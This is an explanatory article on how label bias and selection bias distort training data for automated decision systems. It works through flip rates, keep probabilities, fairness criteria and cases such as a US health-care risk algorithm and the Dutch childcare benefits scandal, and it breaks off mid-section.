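# Label bias and selection bias in training data, and how to model them together

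## Two ways discrimination enters training data

Label bias and selection bias are two faults in the data used to train automated decision systems. Under label bias, the outcome recorded for a person depends partly on the person's group, so some records are wrong. Under selection bias, every record may be right, but the people in the data are not representative of the population. Either fault can make a group look less qualified or less creditworthy than it is, and a system trained on the data will tend to reproduce the difference.

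A labelled dataset is a table with one row per person, containing features, X, such as education or years of experience; the person's group, A; and a label, Y, which is the recorded outcome, such as hired or rejected, or repaid or defaulted. Here the label is binary, and the positive label (Y = 1) is the outcome people want. A classifier is a rule that predicts a new person's label from their features. A training program adjusts the rule's numerical weights until the rule gives high probability to the labels in the table, whether or not those labels are what they should have been. If an employer rejected qualified women, then a rule that rejects qualified women fits the table well. Deleting the group column does not reliably prevent this, because other features often reveal the group, as *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) points out.

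The usual first sign of trouble is a gap in positive rates: a smaller share of one group than of the other has the positive label. Such a gap has several possible histories. Take two groups of 1,000 job applicants, with 500 qualified people in each, and suppose the employer records one of them faithfully, so that its positive rate is 50%. The protected group, meaning the group that the bias disadvantages, could enter the data in any of these ways:

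| Protected group | People in the data | Qualified, labelled positive | Qualified, labelled negative | Unqualified, labelled negative | Positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful record | 1,000 | 500 | 0 | 500 | 50% |
| Wrong labels | 1,000 | 375 | 125 | 500 | 37.5% |
| Missing cases | 800 | 300 | 0 | 500 | 37.5% |

If an assessor wrongly labels a quarter of the qualified people as unqualified, the resulting gap is 12.5 percentage points, and fixing the dataset means correcting 125 labels. The gap is the same size if every label is correct but 200 qualified people are missing from the dataset. In that case, fixing it means adding the missing people.

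If only 375 of the 1,000 people in the protected group were qualified and the employer recorded all of them correctly, the counts would match the wrong-label dataset exactly, so a gap doesn't prove that the data are biased. Data can also be biased without showing a gap. Suppose the assessor marks down the same 125 qualified people, and half of the 500 unqualified people in the protected group never apply. The dataset then has 375 positives among 750 people, a positive rate of 50%, and the gap disappears even though a quarter of the qualified people are still labelled wrongly.

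### Fair labels and the fair distribution

Separating these histories requires a second label for each person. The fair label, Z, is the outcome the person would have received if group membership had played no part. The observed label, Y, is the one in the data. *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory* (Yeom and Tschantz, 2018) gives the example of a court that wants to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but has records only of crimes for which the police caught someone. If the police arrest black Americans more often than white Americans for the same offence, the error rate in the records will depend on race.

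Z is a hypothetical quantity that usually nobody can observe, but researchers use it to state precisely what has gone wrong with Y. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) gave an early version of the idea in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*. They distinguished a "construct space" of the qualities that a decision should rest on, such as an applicant's grit, from an "observed space" of imperfect measurements, such as a score on a grit survey. In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2023) expressed this idea in terms of probabilities and called the result the Fair World Framework. It posits an inaccessible fair distribution P over labels, features and groups. A biasing process distorts P into another distribution, P_D, from which the dataset is sampled.

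Much earlier work treated fairness as a constraint that lowers a classifier's accuracy, with accuracy measured on the available data. Favier and colleagues instead judge a classifier by its accuracy under P, even though it can learn only from a sample of P_D. Equalising the two groups' positive rates is therefore not enough. In the wrong-label dataset, changing the labels of 125 unqualified people to positive would close the gap but move the labels further from the fair ones.

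Favier and colleagues illustrate both biases with real cases. For label bias, they cite an algorithm widely used in American health care that predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their needs. Less money had been spent on black patients than on others with the same needs, so black patients at a given risk score were sicker on average. For selection bias, they cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration's fraud model relied on a dataset built heavily from citizens' tips. Fraud by foreigners was over-represented in that dataset if people reported foreigners more readily than Dutch nationals for the same offence, which Favier and colleagues suggest is plausible but do not establish.

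The fair distribution is fair by stipulation, as Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026) acknowledge in *No evaluation without fair representation*. They take real student records in which the sexes pass at similar rates (the gap is under six percentage points in every dataset they use), declare those records to be the fair world, and then add bias of a known kind and strength. This gives them a Z to compare against, but they have to assume that the original records were right.

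### Four regimes

The decomposition into two faults comes from Wick, Panda and Tristan, in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019). They started from the standard picture in learning theory, where a distribution D generates the cases and a labelling function f assigns each case its label. Either can be flawed. Writing D′ for a skewed distribution and f′ for a biased labelling function gives four regimes:

| | Fair labelling function f | Biased labelling function f′ |
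|---|---|---|
| Representative distribution D | no bias | label bias only |
| Skewed distribution D′ | selection bias only | both biases |

Wick and colleagues complained that fairness researchers moved between regimes without noticing. Researchers would cite biased labels as the reason for building a fairer classifier, then score it against the same biased labels, as though they were working with D and f. A toy problem in the paper illustrates the danger. The cases are points on a disc, and the true positives fill one sector of it. The biased function f′ labels only part of that sector as positive. A learner trained on f′ finds the narrower sector, so it looks accurate when tested against f′ but is much less accurate against f. Wick and colleagues then tested this in simulations where they knew both labels.

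The split between D and f is clean in the disc problem because a point's position determines its label. Real features seldom determine the label. Suppose that six of ten people with the same CV are qualified, and that half of the qualified ones are missing from the data. Three of the remaining seven are qualified, so the positive rate for that CV drops from 60% to about 43%, even though every label is correct. To a learner, this looks like a change in the labelling function, which causes much of the difficulty in modelling the two biases together.

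Two later papers built on the decomposition. *Bias-Tolerant Fair Classification* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) treated both biases as a special kind of label noise, meaning random errors in labels, and combined them into one bias rate for the protected group. Favier and colleagues modelled each bias as a separate random process and worked out the resulting observed distribution for each.

Even in the no-bias regime, a classifier may treat groups unequally. Chen, Johansson and Sontag, in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018), set aside historical bias in the labels and found other sources of unequal error: too few training cases from one group, a model too rigid to fit both groups, or features that predict the outcome better for one group than for the other. More data or better features can remedy some of this inequality, but more data of the same kind will not remedy label bias,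 because the new labels come from the same assessor.

### Three definitions of fairness

Most work on these biases evaluates a classifier against one of three criteria. Ŷ is the prediction, and A is 1 for the protected group and 0 for the other group.

Demographic parity holds when both groups receive positive predictions at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0)

Equal opportunity holds when both groups have the same true positive rate, which is the share of people with a positive label to whom the classifier gives a positive prediction:

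P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0)

Equalized odds requires the same true positive rate and also the same false positive rate, the share of people with a negative label who get a positive prediction:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0), for y = 0 and y = 1

Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds because they thought demographic parity was seriously flawed. It permits careful selection in one group and careless selection in the other. In the example with 500 qualified people per group, an employer could hire 300 qualified people from the other group and 300 people at random from the protected group. Both hiring rates are 30%, so demographic parity holds, but the true positive rate is 60% in the other group and about 30% in the protected group. They also objected that when the true outcome is more common in one group, demographic parity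 rules out even a perfect predictor. Equal opportunity, in turn, does not constrain false positive rates. If the employer hires 300 qualified people from each group and then adds 100 unqualified people from the other group only, the result satisfies equal opportunity but violates equalized odds, because the false positive rate is 20% in the other group and 0% in the protected group.

Hardt and colleagues took Y to be the true outcome. If the observed label Y can differ from the fair label Z, equal opportunity and equalized odds each have two versions, one computed with Y and one with Z, and a classifier can satisfy one version but not the other. Demographic parity doesn't use a label, but it depends on who is in the sample.

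### Two assumptions under one name

Since Z is out of sight, anyone who wants to correct for bias has to assume something about the fair distribution. The literature relies mainly on two assumptions. Equal base rates means that the same share of each group has a positive fair label, so that Z is independent of A:

P(Z = 1 | A = 1) = P(Z = 1 | A = 0)

Equal chances at equal features means that people with the same features have the same probability of a positive fair label whatever their group, so that Z is independent of A once X is known:

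P(Z = 1 | X = x, A = 1) = P(Z = 1 | X = x, A = 0), for every x

Equal base rates don't imply equal chances of being qualified at equal features, or vice versa. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, the only feature is a university degree, and 80% of people with a degree and 20% of people without one are qualified. If 500 people in the other group have degrees, 500 are qualified. If only 250 people in the protected group have degrees, 350 are qualified, so the base rates differ even though people with the same features have the same chance of being qualified. Now suppose the protected group has only 250 graduates because it has had less access to university, but 500 of its members are still qualified. If 80% of its graduates are qualified, 40% of its non-graduates must be, twice the figure for the other group. Base rates are now equal, but lacking a degree means different things in the two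 groups.

Papers call both assumptions "we're all equal", which can easily mislead readers who move between them. Friedler and colleagues coined the phrase to mean that groups look essentially the same in the construct space. Yeom and Tschantz, Wick and colleagues, and Legast and colleagues all use it for equal base rates. Favier and colleagues call equal base rates "statistical parity" and reserve "We're All Equal" for equal chances at equal features, even though Toon Calders co-wrote both that paper and the one by Legast and colleagues. The confusion did little harm at first because the early models satisfied both assumptions. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, assume that features are independent of group and that the fair label is a function of the features, which together imply both.

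Whether either assumption is true depends on facts about the world and partly on the purpose of the decision. Friedler and colleagues imagine one college that admits applicants based on their achievement at the time of application, and another that admits them based on innate potential, regardless of upbringing. The two colleges could have the same information about the same applicants and still reasonably make different assumptions about the groups. Some people also assume equal base rates as a policy, without believing that the rates are equal in fact, because they think differences due to circumstances outside a person's control should not count. Yeom and Tschantz doubt that either equal base rates or the opposite assumption, that the observed labels are correct, is ever likely to be exactly true, and they propose a family of intermediate assumptions indexed by how biased the data are.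 They also note that demographic parity would be absurd in some cases, such as requiring equal rates for men and women when predicting physical strength.

In COMPAS, a widely used dataset of criminal defendants from one Florida county, recorded reoffending rates differ between groups, but the data alone cannot establish why. An analyst who assumes equal base rates will attribute the difference to policing and to how defendants entered the data, while one who trusts the labels will consider it real. Wick and colleagues leave that judgement to the practitioner. In a related result, Hardt and colleagues proved that situations that call for different verdicts on fairness can produce the same joint distribution of label, group and prediction, so no test that uses only those three variables can distinguish them.

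A dataset can rule out some combinations of assumption and bias. Favier and colleagues derived conditions that an observed distribution must meet if it arose from a given combination. When the data meet those conditions, though, more than one biasing process usually fits, and the choice between them matters in practice. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports that measurement bias, where the recorded values are wrong, and historical bias, where past disadvantage has produced real differences, leave very similar patterns in observable data but call for different corrections.

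## Label bias: when the recorded outcome is wrong

Wrong labels that put a group at a disadvantage usually have one of two causes. Sometimes the person who assigns the label is biased. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) gives the example of a CV-scoring system trained on a prejudiced hiring manager's past scores. In other cases, the developers use a proxy for an outcome that is hard to observe, as with the arrest records and medical costs mentioned earlier. A proxy can be biased even if every entry is accurate. A hospital may record a patient's bills accurately, but the total will still understate how ill the patient is if they struggle to get to a doctor.

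### Flip rates and the observed chance

Two numbers for each group describe the errors. The flip rate θ⁻ is the chance that someone with a positive fair label gets a negative observed label, and θ⁺ is the chance of the opposite error:

θ⁻ = P(Y = 0 | Z = 1, A = a)

θ⁺ = P(Y = 1 | Z = 0, A = a)

The assessor who marked down 125 of 500 qualified applicants had a θ⁻ of 0.25 and a θ⁺ of zero for the protected group. Blum and Stangl's model of labelling bias is one-sided in the same way, with each positive in the disadvantaged group turning negative with a fixed probability. Errors can also favour a group. In *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness*, Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues (2023) tested methods of label correction by injecting two patterns of error. The first changed labels to positive in one group only. The second also changed labels to negative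 in the other group at the same rate, imitating an employer who hires too many men and rejects too many women.

Now take everyone in one group with the same features x, and write q for their true chance of a positive fair label. A share q of them deserve a positive label and get it with probability 1 − θ⁻. The remaining 1 − q do not deserve one but get it with probability θ⁺. The observed chance of a positive label is therefore

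P(Y = 1 | x, a) = (1 − θ⁻)q + θ⁺(1 − q) = θ⁺ + (1 − θ⁻ − θ⁺)q

Favier and colleagues state this as a theorem with two parts. The observed chance is a linear function of the true chance, and the distribution of features in each group doesn't change, because nobody enters or leaves the dataset. They assume that a label flip depends only on a person's group and fair label. They call this a "banality of evil" principle and acknowledge that it simplifies how discrimination works.

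The line runs from θ⁺, for people with no chance of being qualified, to 1 − θ⁻, for people who are certainly qualified. It slopes upwards as long as the two flip rates add up to less than one, so the bias preserves the order of people within a group but changes how they compare with people in the other group. Suppose θ⁻ is 0.25 and θ⁺ is 0 in the protected group, and the other group's labels are correct. A protected applicant with a true chance of 0.8 then has an observed chance of 0.6, the same as an applicant from the other group with a true chance of 0.6. An employer who fills posts from the top of a combined list ranked by observed chance will pass over some of the better candidates.

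### How the cutoff moves

A classifier that makes as few errors as possible on the observed labels predicts a positive whenever observed positives outnumber observed negatives among people with the same features:

(1 − θ⁻)q + θ⁺(1 − q) > θ⁻q + (1 − θ⁺)(1 − q)

Collecting the terms gives a condition on the true odds:

q / (1 − q) > (1 − 2θ⁺) / (1 − 2θ⁻)

With faithful labels the right-hand side is 1, so a person needs a true chance above one half. With θ⁻ = 0.25 and θ⁺ = 0 it is 1/0.5 = 2, so a person needs odds of two to one, or a true chance of 2/3. (If cases are missing as well, a further factor multiplies these odds.) The required chance climbs faster as θ⁻ grows:

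| θ⁻ (with θ⁺ = 0) | True chance needed | Observed chance of a person with q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Once θ⁻ reaches one half, even a person who is certain to be qualified has an observed chance of no more than one half, so no one in the group exceeds the classifier's cutoff. The features still carry information about who is qualified, because the observed chance still rises with q.

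In practice the collapse can come sooner, because features seldom predict anyone's outcome with certainty. Blum and Stangl assume that the best possible classifier is wrong about each person with the same probability, η. Everyone it accepts then has a true chance of 1 − η of being positive. If η is one third, that chance is 2/3, and any θ⁻ above 0.25 leaves more observed negatives than positives among the group's strongest candidates. A learner that minimises errors on the observed labels will then reject the whole group. If η is 0.1, the collapse comes at a θ⁻ of about 0.44. A stricter acceptance threshold lowers the amount of bias needed. A lender who accepts only people with a predicted chance of repaying above 80% will accept nobody from a group in which a fifth of the good payers are wrongly recorded as defaulters.

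Under this formula, label errors don't change the cutoff if θ⁻ and θ⁺ are equal and below one half, because the ratio is then 1 and the required chance stays at one half. If one group has θ⁻ = 0.25 and the other has θ⁺ = 0.25, as in the injected pattern that favours men and harms women, the cutoff rises to 2/3 for the women and falls to 1/3 for the men.

These cutoffs assume that the classifier can tell which group a person belongs to, directly or from other features. Suppose it can't, and suppose that people with the same features come equally from both groups and have the same true chance, q. With θ⁻ = 0.25 in one group only, their average observed chance is 0.875q, and the cutoff becomes about 0.57 for everybody. The protected group bears less of the harm, and qualified people in the other group now share it. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025)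 examined this kind of dependence in breast-density classification by flipping 30% of one class's labels in a subgroup of mammograms. It reports that the subgroup's size and how easily it could be told apart each affected fairness in a distinct way. The subgroups reflected differences in imaging hardware, so the result may not carry over to social groups.

### Penalties on a score

A constant flip rate gives the best candidate in a group and one who barely qualifies the same chance of a wrong label. That assumption would be reasonable if a clerk lost a quarter of one group's certificates at random, but not if an examiner took two marks off every script from that group, because a strong script would still pass.

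Legast and colleagues model the examiner's kind of bias. They start from a fair numerical score S, such as an exam mark, and compute a biased score:

S_b = S − β × A × scale + N

Here A is 1 for the protected group and 0 for the other. The strength of the bias is β, which ranges from 0 to 1, and "scale" is half the difference between the highest and lowest scores. N is random noise with a mean of zero. The label is positive if S_b reaches the pass mark.

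Take an exam with marks from 0 to 20 and a pass mark of 10, so that the scale is 10. With β = 0.2, the protected group loses two marks. If the noise has a standard deviation of one mark, the chances of a wrong label are:

| Fair mark | Fair label | Chance of a wrong label, protected group | Chance of a wrong label, other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | fail | 0.1% | 16% |
| 10 | pass | 98% | 50% |
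| 11 | pass | 84% | 16% |
| 12 | pass | 50% | 2% |
| 13 | pass | 16% | 0.1% |
| 14 | pass | 2% | under 0.1% |

Labels flip most often in borderline cases because a penalty changes a label only when it moves the score across the pass mark. The noise affects both groups, so the group without the penalty has some wrong labels too, but these include both wrong passes and wrong fails.

Under this model θ⁻ is an average over people with very different risks of being mislabelled, and its value depends on how the group's marks are distributed. The same two-mark penalty would fail most of a class that scored between 10 and 12 and almost nobody in a class that scored above 15. The linear relation and the ceiling of 1 − θ⁻ no longer hold in general. A learner with features that predict marks well will in effect apply a pass mark of 12 to the protected group and 10 to everyone else, but it will still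 accept outstanding students from the protected group. Injecting errors at a constant rate may therefore give quite different results from injecting the same number of errors through a penalty.

### Errors that depend on other features

*Fair-OBNC* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes label errors that are purely random, those whose rate depends on the true label, and those whose rate also depends on features. It counts group-dependent errors as feature-dependent, since group is itself a feature. The linear relation, however, depends heavily on whether anything besides group and label affects the error rate.

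Suppose θ⁻ in the protected group is 0.4 in one district and 0.1 in another. A group member from the first district with a true chance of 0.8 has an observed chance of 0.48, while one from the second with a true chance of 0.6 has an observed chance of 0.54. The bias reverses their order, so no single cutoff for the group can correct this.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) give a realistic example from policing in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. Two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, where a larger share of offences lead to arrest. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer offences. They are then less likely to offend again but more likely to be arrested again. A model trained to predict arrests, with neighbourhood as an input, will therefore wrongly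 rank them as more likely to reoffend than the other person.

Adding a feature can thus make a model better at predicting the proxy but worse at predicting the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, for models linear in the added feature, this happens when the feature's correlations with the proxy and with the true outcome have opposite signs among people who are alike in their other features. They illustrate this with 25,918 felony cases from one American county. The rearrests were real, but nobody observes reoffending in full, so they simulated it under different assumptions that arrest data cannot decide between. Leaving out neighbourhood improved the predictions of reoffending when they assumed that people from heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record. It made the predictions worse when they assumed that people from those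 areas were sufficiently more likely to reoffend.

### Medical cost as a record of need

The best-documented case of label bias is the American health-care algorithm mentioned earlier. Health systems use such software to choose patients for "high-risk care management", a programme that offers extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. By industry estimates, these tools assess about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) analysed the algorithm at a large academic hospital, covering 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients. The researchers had the tool's inputs, its predictions, the label it had learned to predict, and data on the patients' later health, which outside researchers rarely get.

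The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Counts of diagnoses might understate illness among people who see doctors less often, but laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that black patients were sicker at the same score.

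The tool did not use race as an input, and it predicted the following year's medical costs well for both groups. At the median risk score, black patients had costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995, so a check against the recorded outcome would have found little wrong. The bias came from using cost as a measure of need. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, black patients had costs $1,801 lower per year than white patients. Lack of insurance does not explain this gap, since every patient in the study was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport, work and childcare, and to discrimination and distrust in dealings with doctors.

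This resembles the score-penalty model, with $1,801 as the penalty and the 97th percentile as the pass mark. The fit isn't exact, because the error also appears to have varied with the kind of care. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

To estimate the effect on admissions, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated swapping healthier white patients above the cutoff for sicker black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The black share of those the tool selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That simulation used illnesses the patients turned out to have, which no tool could know in advance. A more practical test was to train new models on the same kind of data with different labels and compare the patients each placed in the top 3%:

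| Label the model learned to predict | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the black share and modestly reduced the ability to predict cost. Doctors' judgement had a much smaller effect. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores. Chance could explain that difference.

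The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

The choice of inputs matters even without a better label. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict cost, using a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. One model used all 150 available predictors, and the other left out past spending and demographics. The smaller model found more patients with at least three chronic diseases, and enrolled more black patients, at every programme size they tried. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, published in 2025, revisits the choice of label. It reports that a tool called AEquity could pick the least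 biased of three candidate labels from a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the data, though this helps only if a better label has already been recorded.

### Outlines in medical images

Recent work has extended the idea to image segmentation, where the label is an outline that effectively gives each pixel a yes-or-no label. Annotators may draw outlines too loosely or too tightly when contrast is low, as it can be on some skin tones. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) stress that these errors cluster at the edges of objects rather than occurring independently across pixels.

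Parikh and colleagues used 2,394 images of skin lesions, each with two to five outlines by different annotators. They kept the real outlines but assigned the loose ones to a chosen share of the images of darker skin, which let them control the link between group and error. Across the controlled experiments, label bias made the groups easier to tell apart in the neural network's learned features. For another skin-lesion dataset, with only one outline per image, they concluded that it was impossible to attribute the disparities to label error alone.

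Label quality can also vary with patients' age. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) reports that automatically generated outlines for younger patients met a high standard only about 70% as often as those for older patients. Age explained just 1% of the variation in quality, but a model trained on these outlines amplified the bias even though the age groups were balanced.

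## Selection bias: when the recorded cases are unrepresentative

A dataset can mislead even if every label in it is correct, because a person's chance of being included may depend on both their group and their outcome. Suppose a company trains a hiring tool on its past applicants. If qualified members of the protected group tend to apply elsewhere and unqualified ones don't, the applicants from that group will be less qualified on average than the group as a whole. Blum and Stangl suggest this could happen for cultural reasons or because the qualified people have other options.

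### Keep probabilities and observed odds

Two keep probabilities describe the process in each group. The first, s₁, is the chance that a person with a positive fair label enters the data, and s₀ is the chance for a person with a negative one:

s₁ = P(kept | Z = 1, A = a)

s₀ = P(kept | Z = 0, A = a)

As with label flips, Favier and colleagues assume that a person's other features make no further difference.

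Take N people from one group who share the same features and have a true chance q of a positive label. Nq of them are positive, and s₁Nq of these enter the data. The other N(1 − q) are negative, and s₀N(1 − q) of these enter. Dividing the first count by the second gives the observed odds, meaning the number of recorded positives for each recorded negative:

P(Y = 1 | x, a) / P(Y = 0 | x, a) = (s₁ / s₀) × q / (1 − q)

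The probabilities on the left are those in the sample. Favier and colleagues prove the relation with Bayes' theorem and show that it also holds for a group as a whole, with the group's base rate in place of q.

Suppose half of the protected group's qualified people are missing but all the unqualified ones are present, so that s₁ = 0.5 and s₀ = 1. The observed odds of being qualified are then half the true odds, whatever a person's features. Someone with a true chance of 0.8 has odds of 4 to 1, which fall to 2 to 1, an observed chance of 0.67. A true chance of 0.5 becomes 0.33, while 0.99 only drops to 0.98. People who are certain to be qualified keep an observed chance of 1, because everyone like them who enters the data is qualified. Selection therefore lowers the observed chance most in the middle of the range, whereas a one-sided flip rate lowers it most for the strongest candidates. Both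 biases preserve the ranking of people within a group by their chance of being qualified.

### Over-sampling one group and under-sampling the other

Only the ratio of s₁ to s₀ affects the odds. Keeping people with probabilities s₁ = 0.1 and s₀ = 0.2 distorts the odds exactly as much as s₁ = 0.5 and s₀ = 1, although the second pair leaves five times as many people in the data. If s₁ and s₀ are equal, the group shrinks but its odds stay the same. Having fewer cases makes estimates of those odds less reliable. Collecting more data in the same way will fix that, but it won't correct the distortion from a ratio other than 1.

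The gap between two groups depends on how their ratios compare, so different faults can produce the same gap. Suppose each group has 500 qualified and 500 unqualified people. If half the protected group's qualified people are missing from the data, its positive rate is 250 out of 750, or 33%, against 50% in the other group. If instead the protected group is represented accurately, but the other group's data includes all of its qualified people (s₁ = 1) and only half of its unqualified people (s₀ = 0.5), the other group's positive rate is 500 out of 750, or 67%, against 50% in the protected group. In both cases the gap is 17 percentage points, and the protected group's odds of a positive label are half the other group's. Blum and Stangl similarly note that, within a single group, dropping positives is equivalent to over-representing negatives.

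The two datasets also produce the same combined ranking, in which a protected applicant ranks level with an applicant from the other group who has half the true odds. An employer who fills a fixed number of posts from the top of the list will therefore hire the same people whichever dataset is used. But an employer who accepts everyone above a fixed observed chance will reject too many protected applicants if the protected group's positives were under-sampled, and will accept too many applicants from the other group if that group's positives were over-sampled.

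### The cutoff under selection

A classifier that makes as few errors as possible on the sample predicts a positive when the observed odds are above 1. In terms of the true odds, this means

q / (1 − q) > s₀ / s₁

With s₁ = 0.5 and s₀ = 1, a person needs a true chance above 2/3 (odds above 2 to 1). In the over-sampled group, where the values are swapped, a true chance above 1/3 is enough.

| s₁ (with s₀ = 1) | True chance needed | Observed chance of a person with q = 0.8 |
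|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.29 |

The required chance approaches 1 as more positives go missing. Unlike under label bias, it stays below 1 as long as some positives enter the data.

Losing half the positives moves this cutoff to 2/3, as mislabelling a quarter of them did, but the two faults have different effects at a stricter threshold. If the lender requires an observed chance of repaying above 80%, nobody is accepted from a group with a quarter of its good payers mislabelled. If half the good payers are missing instead, the required observed odds of 4 to 1 correspond to true odds of 8 to 1, or a true chance of about 0.89, which some applicants will exceed.

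### When missing positives do no lasting harm

The damage from selection depends on how well the features predict the label. In Blum and Stangl's model of under-representation, each positive in the disadvantaged group stays in the data with fixed probability s₁, and all the negatives stay. As before, η is the chance that the best possible classifier is wrong about any given person.

If η is zero, the features determine the label exactly, and everyone on the accepted side of the best rule is positive. Discarding some of them leaves fewer examples in that region, but all of them are still positive. A learner with enough data will therefore find the right boundary for any s₁ above zero.

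This reassurance depends on Blum and Stangl's assumption that the learner can express the right rule. If its rules are too simple to separate positives from negatives, the learner can reduce one kind of error only by making more of the other. Missing positives make errors on positives look rarer than they are, which pushes the learner toward rules that make more of those errors, even if η is zero.

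If η is above zero, some negatives lie on the accepted side of the rule, and removing positives makes them a larger share of what remains. Blum and Stangl illustrate this with half of the group on each side of the boundary, η = 1/3 and s₁ = 1/3. For a group of 180 people, the counts would be:

| Side of the best rule | Positives in the population | Positives in the data | Negatives (all kept) |
|---|---|---|---|
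| Accepted | 60 | 20 | 30 |
| Rejected | 30 | 10 | 60 |

On these data the best rule makes 40 errors, accepting 30 negatives and rejecting 10 positives. Rejecting everyone makes 30 errors, so a learner that minimises errors on the sample will reject the entire group.

The collapse occurs when s₁ falls below η/(1 − η). This means losing more than half of the positives when η = 1/3, more than about 89% when η = 0.1, and more than about 99% when η = 0.01. Good features therefore protect much more against selection than against wrong labels, because even perfect features cannot prevent a collapse when the label flip rate exceeds one half.

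Blum and Stangl let the best rule differ between the two groups. They note that if one rule were best for both, an analyst could learn it from the group whose data are unbiased in their model, and the bias in the other group's data would not matter.

### Changes in the group's features

Unlike label bias, selection by outcome also changes the distribution of features within a group, whenever those features are related to the outcome.

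A hypothetical protected group has 1,000 people, half of them graduates, and 80% of the graduates and 20% of the others are qualified. If half of the qualified people are missing from the data, 200 qualified and 100 unqualified graduates remain, along with 50 qualified and 400 unqualified non-graduates. Graduates now make up 300 of the 750 people in the data, or 40%, so the group looks less educated as well as less qualified. A rule that accepts all graduates and no one else would accept 50% of the group in the population but only 40% in the sample, which distorts any check of demographic parity.

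Selection on features alone, by contrast, can change a group's overall positive rate but not the odds for people with the same features. If graduates were half as likely as others to enter the data, whether or not they were qualified, 250 graduates would remain among 750 people. Their share would fall to a third, but 80% of them would still be qualified. The group's overall positive rate would drop to 40%.

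### Random removal, self-selection and malicious selection

Legast and colleagues model three ways people can be missing from the data, which differ in how they affect the distribution within each group.

Under random selection, each member of the protected group has the same chance of being left out. This can happen when data about a group are harder to obtain. The people who remain still represent their group accurately, because s₁ and s₀ are equal.

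Under self-selection, members of the protected group with lower scores are more likely to be missing from the data. Legast and colleagues give the example of jobs associated with men, where less qualified women are less likely to apply than similarly qualified men. This changes the distribution within the protected group, so the women in the data are better qualified on average than women in the population.

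Under malicious selection, someone removes people with positive labels from the protected group and people with negative labels from the other group to exaggerate the difference between the groups. This changes the distribution within both groups.

To compare them, take 500 qualified and 500 unqualified people in each group, and suppose that each kind of selection removes half of the people it targets. For simplicity, let self-selection deter only the unqualified:

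| Kind of selection | Positive rate, protected group | Positive rate, other group | True chance needed, protected group | True chance needed, other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Self-selection | 67% | 50% | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Malicious | 33% | 67% | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Self-selection moves the cutoff in the protected group's favour, even though a disadvantage may cause it. A classifier trained on confident applicants will be too lenient if less qualified women later apply.

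The table shows self-selection as depending only on the label, but in the model it depends on the score. If a student's chance of entering the data is their mark divided by 20, a student with 10 marks is included with probability 0.5 and a student with 15 with probability 0.75, though both have passed. s₁ and s₀ are then averages over students with different chances of being included, so the ratio s₁/s₀ generally varies with features that predict the mark. The odds relation holds with a separate ratio for each set of features, so no single cutoff for the group can correct the bias.

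All three versions also assume that people enter the data independently of any decision about them. This assumption fails when, for instance, a bank has repayment records only for the applicants it lends to.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Investigators have documented the Dutch childcare benefits scandal thoroughly, but the biased selection that Favier and colleagues suspect is the part with the least evidence.

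The Dutch tax administration paid childcare benefit to about 583,000 households, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the national data protection authority. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the "risk classification model" that the administration adopted in 2013 to score how likely applications were to be inaccurate. Part of the model was self-learning, so it could change how it worked without anyone reprogramming it. When the model selected parents, the administration suspended their payments and investigated them. Officials could not see what had produced a score, and parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer.

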